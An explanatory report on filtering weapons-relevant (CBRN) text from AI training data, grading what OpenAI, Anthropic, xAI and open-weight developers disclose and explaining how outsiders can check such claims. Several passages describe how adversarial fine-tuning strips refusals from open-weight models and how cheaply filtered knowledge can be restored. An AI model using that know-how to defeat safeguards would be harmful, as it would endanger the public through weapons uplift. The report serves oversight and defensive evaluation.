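# Filtering weapons-relevant data out of AI training: what developers claim and how outsiders can check

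## What a filtering claim asserts

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen documents from an AI model's training text before training starts. Some developers say they filter out text that would help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, reasoning that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. They usually say so in a system card or model card, the document a developer publishes with a model about its training, tests and safeguards.

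### How a model learns, and where the filter sits

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs up to trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. The model learns facts in the process, because predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant, partly by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models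 acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which is why filtering the data at that stage looks attractive.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the stages of training at current scale. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, whereas users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 35% were English web pages, about 35% computer code and 24% scientific and technical text. It then ran two further rounds of training, which it calls midtraining, on selected technical material, followed by supervised fine-tuning and four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts at tasks.

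A weapons filter is applied to the training corpus, which developers also clean heavily for reasons unrelated to weapons. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact duplicates alone. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines DCLM-Baseline, a quality filter that kept roughly 2% of a pool of web pages. Nearly every corpus is therefore "filtered" in some sense. Quality rules can also remove technical text unintentionally. Reflection AI calculated that one standard set would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its web collections of mathematics, code and science, so it built separate pipelines to keep them. A developer who keeps technical pages this way may also keep hazardous ones, unless a filter specifically targets them.

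That specific filter usually has two passes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, distinguishes rule-based filters, which match keywords or block web domains, from classifiers, which are small models that score a text for its content. Developers can use one after the other, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology adjacent to biological weapons, which produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the paper. A program looked up the terms in every document and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. The rest could go on to a classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, which rejected every text that scored above a threshold. Because the blocklist cleared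 so many documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model.

The developer has to judge where to set the filter's threshold. A stricter setting raises recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, but lowers precision, the share of removed documents that were in fact hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that a developer will inevitably either keep some dangerous text or lose some useful text. The unit of removal also matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they suppressed medical knowledge as well as document filtering did, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

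### What filtering is not

Developers list filtering beside other safeguards that work differently. Refusal training comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. Unlearning also comes after pretraining and tries to damage that knowledge through further training. Filters on a running service check users' requests and the model's answers and block some of them. "We filter CBRN content" may refer to this last kind, so a reader has to check whether the developer means training text or live traffic.

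Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, argue for filtering because refusal training and output filters leave the capability intact, and fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what unlearning removed. These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove the output filter and use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training to strip out safeguards or restore missing knowledge.

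Published experiments mostly support the claim that filtering reduces hazardous knowledge with little loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which then scored close to chance on questions about weapons-adjacent biology, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut the above-chance part of an Anthropic research model's score on a CBRN test by a third. Rathi and Radford found that the effect grew with model size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues saw the same up to 5 billion. The trend is encouraging, but these models are small compared with Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, so applying the results to Beam requires a long extrapolation.

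Any side effects of filtering fall mainly on neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a corpus. The resulting models' error score for predicting correct answers to test questions rose by 1.2 to 1.4 on medicine and by 0.3 to 0.5 on biology, and hardly changed on general subjects. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works well against whole scientific fields but poorly against niche topics or tendencies such as toxic language, and they cite one implementation, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that had little effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities" and lists cost, filtering errors and damage to the corpus as obstacles.

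A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. EleutherAI reports that its filtered models scored near chance when answering from memory, but nearly as well as unfiltered models when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An assistant with web search can retrieve such text on its own.

### Five assertions in one sentence

Take the bare sentence "we filtered hazardous data from our training corpus". Whoever publishes it asserts five things, or at least invites the reader to assume them:

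1. The policy covers the right content.
2. The filter catches that content.
3. Every data source and every training stage passed through the filter.
4. This corpus produced these weights.
5. The model lacks the knowledge as a result.

Each can be false while the others are true, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The policy is the developer's own definition of hazardous data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows why that definition matters. The researchers worked with models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and drew up six nested exclusion lists, ranging from influenza A alone to all viral proteins and their close relatives. A developer using any of the six could truthfully write "we removed viral proteins." The breadth of a list also did not predict its effect.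 When the researchers removed every viral protein from the training data of their largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, while performance on a test of predicting the effects of mutations barely fell for the family that includes influenza.

O'Brien and colleagues set the definitional problem aside and used an existing benchmark as their target. That is reasonable in research, but a developer concerned with real hazards cannot do the same. To check the developer's policy, biosecurity or chemical-weapons specialists have to read its definition and challenge it. Measuring the filter's accuracy cannot replace this review, because accuracy means agreement with the policy.

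The claim that a filter catches what the policy describes is a claim about recall, the share of targeted documents that the filter removes. Filters can miss targeted knowledge because small pieces of it appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from a mostly English corpus because English pages occasionally quote a French sentence. Casper and colleagues add that web text comes in many languages, which an English keyword list would largely miss. To check recall, someone has to draw a random sample from the real corpus, including documents the filter kept, have experts label it, and compare the labels with the filter's decisions. Filtering can still work despite some leakage, meaning hazardous documents that remain in the corpus. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier worked well if they set it to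 remove more, given enough pretraining computation.

Coverage, meaning which data the filter ran on, is the part of a filtering claim that a short statement most easily leaves unclear. Beam's corpus combined public web crawls with pages from commercial providers, code, and PDFs that software had converted to text; non-English pages went through a separate process. Midtraining, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning each added material, and in part of the reinforcement learning the model searched the web. A developer can write "we filtered our pretraining data" after thoroughly filtering the English web crawl but not the licensed scientific papers. The later, smaller stages need particular attention because developers put a lot of technical text in them. O'Brien and colleagues followed their main run of 500 billion tokens with a final 50 billion that were richer in specialist material,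 and filtered the two separately; the keyword pass flagged 8.4% of documents in the first and 9.4% in the second. Missed documents also matter more when training repeats them. Reflection AI ran through its scientific and technical text 2.1 times on average, so Beam would have seen a missed document in that pool about twice. Outsiders need an inventory of sources and stages that records which filter ran on each, and permission to sample from every entry.

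Even if all of that checks out, the inspected corpus might not be the one behind the released model. A developer may have filtered one run and released another, or continued training afterwards on other data. Chen and colleagues' result, for instance, concerns research models that Anthropic trained in pairs for comparison, and does not by itself show how the company trained any model it has released. Reading policies and sampling documents cannot show which corpus produced a set of weights, so the evidence has to come from the training run. Early on, a developer can publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data, so that nobody can swap the data unnoticed later. An outsider can then re-run part of the training. Alternatively, special hardware or a cryptographic protocol can produce an attestation, a signed statement that a given computation ran on given inputs.

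Tests on the finished model address only the last assertion, that the model lacks the knowledge. They can refute a filtering claim more easily than they can confirm one. If the model answers hazardous questions well, the policy, the filter or the coverage failed, but testers cannot tell which from the score. If it answers badly, the cause could be refusal training, unlearning or a generally weak model rather than filtering. Separating these causes requires an unfiltered twin, a model that the developer trains in the same way on the same corpus without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained one, and comparing the two models lets them attribute the missing knowledge to the missing documents.

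"As a result" also depends on an inference that can fail even when the first four assertions hold. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that if a developer trains only on safe data, drawn independently of the harmful data, the mutual information between the excluded sample and the resulting weights is zero, meaning the weights carry no trace of that sample. But safe data can support the harmful task without containing any of the excluded text, and the proof puts no limit on how easily the model will learn the task later. Glarou and Jaggi make the practical point that a filter's scores only estimate what the model will learn from the remaining documents, so knowledge can persist after careful selection. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has rightly approved.

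The statement that a model lacks certain knowledge doesn't assert that the gap will last, though readers tend to infer this. Maiwald and colleagues restored what filtering had removed from their largest protein model for an estimated 47 to 79 dollars of computing time, given access to the removed sequences. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly a novel's length, to predict such articles as well as its unfiltered twin. When they also trained the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining, the figure rose to about 2 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, on a different measure, still trailed the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens. How long the gap lasts seems to depend heavily on the subject, the model and the measure.

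### A scale for grading statements

Developers differ widely in how much they give a reader to work with. A five-step scale makes their statements comparable:

1. Silence: the developer publishes nothing about filtering.
2. Unspecific filtering: the developer mentions removing "harmful", "unsafe" or "low-quality" content and names no weapons domain.
3. A weapons domain named: the developer states that it removed, say, CBRN or biological-weapons text, and stops there.
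4. The method described: the developer explains what its policy counts as hazardous, what kind of filter it used and on which data.
5. Figures given: the developer adds numbers, such as the share of documents removed, the filter's recall and precision, or the difference from an unfiltered twin.

Reflection AI's introduction to Beam, which reports that pretraining "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information), is at step two. The company publishes many figures about its quality filters, but these don't count because the scale covers only disclosures about weapons-relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues' paper is at step five. They wrote in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged success. Casper and colleagues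 still find that model cards often omit the amount of data filtered and the computation used to filter it.

The scale measures how much a developer discloses. A developer that says nothing may have an excellent filter, and the figures a developer publishes at step five may be wrong. Each step gives outsiders more to criticize. Naming a domain gives them a rough idea of the policy. A description of the method lets specialists criticize the policy, the coverage and the filter's likely blind spots, and figures let them test the filter's accuracy and its effect on the model. No statement at any step proves that the model was trained on the corpus described.

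The steps are cumulative. A developer that reports removing 2% of documents as CBRN-related, without explaining how it identified them, is still at step three because a reader cannot tell which documents the 2% includes.

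## What closed-model developers have said

Closed developers discuss filtering in several kinds of document, and the same company can be specific in one and vague in another. Grading them on the five-step scale therefore starts with finding what they have written.

### Where to look

The system card is the obvious place to start, and a reader needs both its short section on data and training, usually near the front, and its longer section on safeguards against catastrophic misuse, usually near the back. In OpenAI's card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the data section gives only one example of what the filters keep out, sexual content involving a minor (OpenAI, 2025). Six pages later, a list of mitigations adds "removing sensitive content that could enable CBRN proliferation". Someone who stopped at the data section would put the card at step two, unspecific filtering, but the whole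 card reaches step three, a named weapons domain. A quick search of the full text for "pre-train", "filter", "CBRN" and "classifier" avoids this mistake.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a training summary, which describes the content they trained on. They all fill in the same form, so their answers are easy to compare. The useful fields are the description of the text data, the entries for each type of source, the field on removing illegal content, and an optional last field for anything else about data processing, where a developer could mention a weapons filter.

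Safety frameworks, research posts and transparency pages are also worth reading. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities, so it may contain a promise to filter, which is weaker than a report that the developer has filtered. Research posts have the most technical detail, but they often describe models that the company never released. Transparency pages summarize the system cards in less detail.

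Developers also revise these documents. OpenAI logged changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on three dates in the four weeks after release. None of the logged changes concerns training data, but anyone who relies on a card's wording should save a dated copy.

If a search finds no statement that a developer filters weapons-relevant data out of training, the result falls into one of three categories. "Said it does not" means the developer explicitly denied filtering. "Said nothing" means a document had an obvious place for the information and the developer left it out. "Not found" means only that a search of certain documents found no statement, so another document may contain one.

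### OpenAI

OpenAI's most detailed statement about filtering a closed model's training data is in its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024). The company lists CBRN among the kinds of data it removes before training, along with violence, hateful content and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It says it uses its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, and "safety classifiers". The card reaches step three, and part of step four because it identifies the kind of filter. However, OpenAI does not explain what it counts as CBRN content or say whether the filter covered all of its sources, which included web crawls, public datasets and paywalled archives from partners.

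OpenAI also wrote that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. It described the filter as an additional layer of defence.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI publishes accuracy figures for a classifier that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice, but none for the data filter. It reports that the voice classifier has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for English conversations. The comparison is a little unfair, since voices are probably much easier to label than biology papers.

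OpenAI's description of data filtering became more general in December 2024, when the *o1 System Card* (2024) referred to "harmful or sensitive content" and gave CSAM as the only example. On its own, that passage is at step two. Eight weeks later, the o3-mini card listed the removal of CBRN content among the mitigations "introduced in o-series", a family that includes o1. By that account, o1 had a CBRN filter too. The word "introduced" is puzzling, because OpenAI had already described CBRN filtering for GPT-4o. A reader cannot tell whether the o-series had a new filter or the existing one.

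OpenAI reused the general passage for o3 and o4-mini and again in the data section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). There OpenAI names sexual content involving a minor but no weapons domain, so the section is at step two. OpenAI now writes that the filters "help prevent" the use of harmful content, whereas it wrote "prevent" in the o1 and o3-mini cards. The newer wording is more accurate because every filter lets some harmful content through.

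GPT-5's training data quite likely went through some CBRN filter. In the card for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released the same month, OpenAI wrote that it had reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, so it still had those filters and was still using them. But this is an inference from a different model's card. OpenAI doesn't claim in GPT-5's data section that it filtered the data this way, so nobody could use that section to hold the company to it.

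OpenAI shortened the statement further for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering: OpenAI trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them through its "data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information". The sentence no longer mentions harmful content, even in general terms, and only just reaches step two.

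The card's long chapter on safeguards does not describe a data filter. OpenAI summarises its defences as refusals by the model, monitors on the running service, and later detection and disruption of misuse. For biology, it also describes safety training, classifiers that read the model's internal activity, a two-stage monitor, account bans and a programme of wider access for vetted researchers. All of these act after pretraining. OpenAI says the chapter is a public summary of an internal report containing details it considers unsuitable for publication, so a data filter could be among the omissions.

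OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, attributes part of the model's better alignment (its tendency to stay within what users and OpenAI have authorised) to changes in the composition of its pretraining data. OpenAI was therefore adjusting the corpus for safety reasons and was willing to say so briefly, but it did not connect those changes with weapons.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives somewhat more detail. It describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". As worded, that covers web data, partner data, synthetic data and text by human authors. The entries for individual sources mention safety filtering again for public datasets and pages from OpenAI's own crawler, but not for partnerships, other private datasets, synthetic data or material from its contractors. This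 might mean nothing, since the general description comes first, or it might mean that the filter ran mainly on web text.

Coverage matters for Astra because OpenAI lists academic, research and patent repositories among the most relevant domains it crawled, and most of a weapons filter's difficult cases would be in collections like these. It also matters because some of the synthetic text came from earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, and a model can reproduce hazardous facts from its own training data.

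OpenAI is more specific about tools for handling illegal content. It writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, matching against digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers, which does not commit it to using any of them. It entered "N/A" in the optional last field. Together, the card and the summary leave Astra at step two. The summary counts as "said nothing" about a weapons filter because the form had room to describe one.

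OpenAI's estimate of the danger rose over the same two years. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, it rated GPT-4o's CBRN risk as low and o3-mini's as medium. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, and it treats Astra the same way. OpenAI named a CBRN filter for GPT-4o, but the data sections for the two flagships it treats as High do not name one. The documents do not show why. OpenAI may have decided that the filter added little to its other safeguards or that describing it was unwise, or it may have just shortened a standard paragraph.

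Astra's test results do not settle the matter either. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while the 36 virologists recruited by the test's makers averaged 22.1%. A model with that score clearly has, or can work out, a lot of specialist virology. This would count against a claim to have removed virology, but OpenAI claims only to have filtered for "safety". It never defines the word, so no test score could contradict the claim.

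Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reached a similarly low assessment. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on a long list of yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI got zero on all three that concern data processing: which methods it uses, what each is for, and how it carries each one out. The assessors based these scores on the standard passage from the o3 and o4-mini card, in which they found "no substantive information". Their example of an answer that would have earned the point on methods is only a numbered pipeline of six steps, from stripping web formatting to splitting text into tokens. However, the indicators cover data processing in general, so a developer could earn all three points without mentioning weapons.

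When EleutherAI published its own filtering results, its leader, Stella Biderman, said of the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She pointed to OpenAI's hints about GPT-4o and its open-weight model as partial exceptions.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of CBRN filtering by any closed developer discussed here, and it covers models built for an experiment. Chen and colleagues first compared ways to recognise harmful documents. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. They gave a large one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written description of prohibited CBRN content and asked it to flag violations. They also tried a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, which they expected to predict such text better than an ordinary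 model would. The methods that needed the least compute were a simple word-statistics classifier and a count of listed names that warrant caution.

They compared the methods by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1. The large prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one 0.94. The researchers used the small model for the scan because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

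These F1 scores do not show how precise Anthropic's filter was on real training data. Anthropic had no labelled documents, so its researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training to write harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They made the harmless ones in a similar way from ordinary science questions. Real corpora differ mainly in that harmful documents are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 score is 0.94. In a corpus where one document in a thousand is harmful, more than 98% of what it removes would be harmless. Anthropic chose its own threshold for the real run, so this example does not estimate that filter's precision.

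When the researchers added the prompted model, which had the best F1 score, as a second check on what the small model had flagged, the resulting filter no longer reduced CBRN performance, which instead rose slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a short written description may not capture what counts as harmful. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, which is evidence about precision. They report no such reading of the documents that the filter kept, so its recall on real text is unknown.

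Anthropic's researchers compared each filtered model with an unfiltered counterpart. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples, since having less data could itself have lowered the filtered model's scores. On CBRN questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction in Anthropic's headline. Scores on general knowledge, science, prose and code did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some filtering thresholds and falling at others.

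The paired comparison is the most valuable part of the post, because few developers train a matching unfiltered model and report the result. However, the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge, and Anthropic describes its size only as "medium" and does not give the share of documents removed. As a disclosure about research models, the post is at step five, figures given.

Anthropic's statements about its products are much shorter. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that summarise its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in almost the same words. The company says it used several methods of cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification", but does not explain what the classification was for. It could be CBRN filtering or sorting web pages by quality or language, which every large developer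 does.

The Hub discusses weapons at length. Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it uses automated filters to detect and block attempts to get such help. These filters act on live conversations, though a reader who searches the page for "filter" and "biological" could easily mistake them for filters on the training data.

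Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 2026, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources that include web crawls, licensed datasets, and books or other physical texts the company acquired. Under illegal content, Anthropic writes that it takes protective measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Removing illegal content would catch weapons text only where the text itself is unlawful, and an ordinary published virology paper is not. The summary makes no general statement about safety filtering, although OpenAI made one for Astra, and Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the optional last field. The summary is at step two, and its label for weapons filtering is again "said nothing".

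Anthropic's research post, its Opus 5 training summary and the Hub's descriptions of training data neither confirm nor deny that Anthropic filters CBRN text out of what it trains its commercial models on, so the answer is "not found". The next places to check are the full system cards and the Risk Reports, the longer documents in which Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks.

This experiment doesn't establish whether Anthropic adopted the filter. Adoption is a reasonable guess, because the filter caused almost no loss of useful abilities. However, the measured benefit was small, the test model was far weaker than the ones Anthropic sells, and the company may have judged that filters on live conversations do more. Customers and regulators who need to know should ask Anthropic which released models, if any, the filter covered.

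### xAI

xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of its Grok 4 model, has a sentence very close to Anthropic's with a purpose attached. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company writes that it filtered the training data by methods such as deduplication and classification, "to ensure data quality and safety". That is step two. As at Anthropic, the specific language about weapons belongs to the running service, where xAI describes filters that reject requests concerning biological and chemical weapons.

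xAI also tested the model with its safeguards removed, and it scored 85.2% on the biology part of WMDP and 77.5% on the chemistry part. So Grok 4 Fast knows most of what this test covers. The scores do not make xAI's sentence false, because the company never claimed to have removed such knowledge. They do show how little a phrase like "quality and safety" should reassure a reader. They also put Anthropic's experiment in proportion, since its unfiltered model got only about a third of the CBRN questions right. The statement dates from September 2025 and covers Grok 4 Fast, so it cannot stand in for xAI's later models.

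### The grades

Each grade in the table is based on the document's own wording. The table includes a note where a grade is based only on the data section of a longer card, because a later section could raise the grade, as one did for o3-mini.

| Developer | Model and document | Date | Short quotation | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, system card | August 2024 | "hateful content, violence, and CBRN" | 3, weapons domain named |
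| OpenAI | o1, system card (data section) | December 2024 | "explicit materials such as CSAM" | 2, unspecific |
| OpenAI | o3-mini, system card | January 2025 | "content that could enable CBRN proliferation" | 3, weapons domain named |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, system card (data section) | 2025 | "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" | 2, unspecific |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, system card (data section) | August 2025 | "sexual content involving a minor" | 2, unspecific |
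| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, system card | September 2026 | "filtered through our data processing pipeline" | 2, unspecific |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, training summary | September 2026 | "curated and filtered for quality and safety" | 2, unspecific |
| Anthropic | Unreleased research models, blog post | August 2025 | "pretrained models from scratch on the filtered dataset" | 5, figures given |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, training summary | July 2026 | "remove illegal content from the training corpus" | 2, unspecific |
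| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Transparency Hub | October 2026 | "including deduplication and classification" | 2, unspecific |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast, model card | September 2025 | "to ensure data quality and safety" | 2, unspecific |

No released model in the table gets past step three, and the latest entry at step three is from January 2025. "Said it does not" applies to none of the three companies, since none denies filtering for weapons in these documents. OpenAI came closest when it wrote in the GPT-4o card that most of the useful work happens after pretraining, but it also reported a CBRN filter there.

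The table does not grade Google, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft because it draws only on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "Ungraded" therefore does not mean "not found", and it is no evidence of what these four companies filter or disclose. Anyone assessing one of their models should start with the system or model card for that exact model, read both the data and safeguards sections, and then compare them with the training summary if the developer offers the model in the EU.

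## What open-weight developers have said

For a closed model, a data filter is one safeguard among several, and OpenAI described its GPT-4o filter that way. Publishing a model's weights disables most of the other safeguards, so how the developer handled the training data matters much more, and a vague statement about it leaves outsiders knowing less about how the model is safeguarded.

### Why the claim carries more weight

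A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that users had worked with Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on someone else's hardware. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that once the weights are public, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop them refusing or to make them actively harmful, and OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

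In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

Safeguards can fail even when nobody attacks them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikitext, which is ordinary encyclopedia text with no hazardous biology. Safeguards that merely suppress knowledge broke down, while the filtered models regained none of the hazardous knowledge. In a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly warn companies that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its performance.

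*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, rates two techniques as most important for open-weight models: curating the training data, which lowers the risk, and audits with full access to the model, which measure it. The institute calls these ratings best guesses. It reasons that an attacker can undo existing fine-tuned defences in minutes with dozens of examples, whereas filtering resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well in its joint work with O'Brien. Filtering is therefore an obvious safeguard for a developer to cite when defending an open release, but no one else can correct the decision if the claim turns out to be hollow.

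The US administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If that holds, American buyers will depend even more on what developers themselves write about their models.

Open release also makes it harder to know whether a copy is the model the developer described, which is rarely in doubt with closed models. A developer's statement about filtering covers only the original file, but anyone can modify a model and upload it again under a similar name, perhaps after training it on the text the developer removed. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published, before they test how the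 model behaves.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. OpenAI writes in their model card that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o.

OpenAI does not define hazardous biosecurity knowledge in the gpt-oss card or the earlier GPT-4o card. The data section of the gpt-oss card also omits the share of documents removed and the filter's error rates.

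For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter it had built for a closed model, where some leakage is tolerable because refusals and monitors provide further protection. An attacker can remove those protections from gpt-oss, so a stricter filtering threshold would have made sense. OpenAI does not say whether it changed the threshold.

The statement also covers only pretraining. After pretraining, OpenAI trained the models on problems from coding, mathematics, science "and more", and taught them to use a web browser. OpenAI does not mention a filter in the card's description of these stages.

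The only figure comes from the companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They report that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related pretraining datasets "by a factor of approximately two", meaning it kept only about half of the data. They do not name the datasets, give their size, or explain how OpenAI chose what to keep.

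Halving a dataset is much less precise than filtering it. Suppose OpenAI dropped documents at random, and some hazardous fact appeared in *k* documents in the original dataset. The chance of removing every copy would be (1/2)^*k*, or 50% for a fact stated once, about 3% for one stated five times and 0.1% for one stated ten times. Of ten copies, five would remain on average, compared with half a copy after a filter with 95% recall. The filter would also keep the harmless biology that random deletion throws out. Downsampling mostly reduces how often a subject appears in the training data, and it works best on facts that are already rare.

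Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect of downsampling by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not downsampled in this way. They gave o4-mini the same additional training to reduce refusals that they had given gpt-oss. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not, and they concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect.

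The difference the researchers describe between the two models is the downsampling. OpenAI listed CBRN filtering among the safeguards of its o-series, so o4-mini had probably been through a CBRN filter too. If so, the comparison shows almost nothing about what the filter did. The result is easy to over-read, partly because the researchers present it under the heading of "filtering" and sum it up as showing that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues also cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering did little.

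OpenAI's o4-mini is also a different model with its own training, not an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so other differences between the two could hide a gap in biology. The size of the cut is also unclear. The researchers write in one place that gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pretraining data, and in another that OpenAI downsampled "several" such datasets. If general web pages and other collections kept their biology, the actual reduction was less than half.

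Training a proper twin would have been expensive but feasible. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller model took slightly more than a tenth of that. At $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, a second run would cost about $8.4 million for the large model and a little under $1 million for the small one. OpenAI could have learned a good deal from a twin of the small model.

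Wallace and colleagues tentatively infer that if the missing biology made so little difference, attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. This reassuring inference may well be true, but the reason would be that filtering removed little of the model's ability.

OpenAI based its case for releasing the gpt-oss weights on tests of an adversarially fine-tuned version, not on the filter. It found that this version still fell short of its High threshold for biology, and noted that other open models already scored about as well on most tests. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method of the fine-tuning tests but not the merits of releasing the weights.

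On the five-step scale, gpt-oss is at step three, which means the developer has named a weapons domain. The downsampling figure does not raise it to step five, because OpenAI has not explained what it counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used the gpt-oss model card as their example when they criticised developers for giving so little detail about filtering.

### Muse Glimmer

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, reproduces Meta's model card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Meta describes the training data as public content, third-party data and information from its own products, "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". "Curated" could include safety filtering, but it could just as easily mean labelling or formatting.

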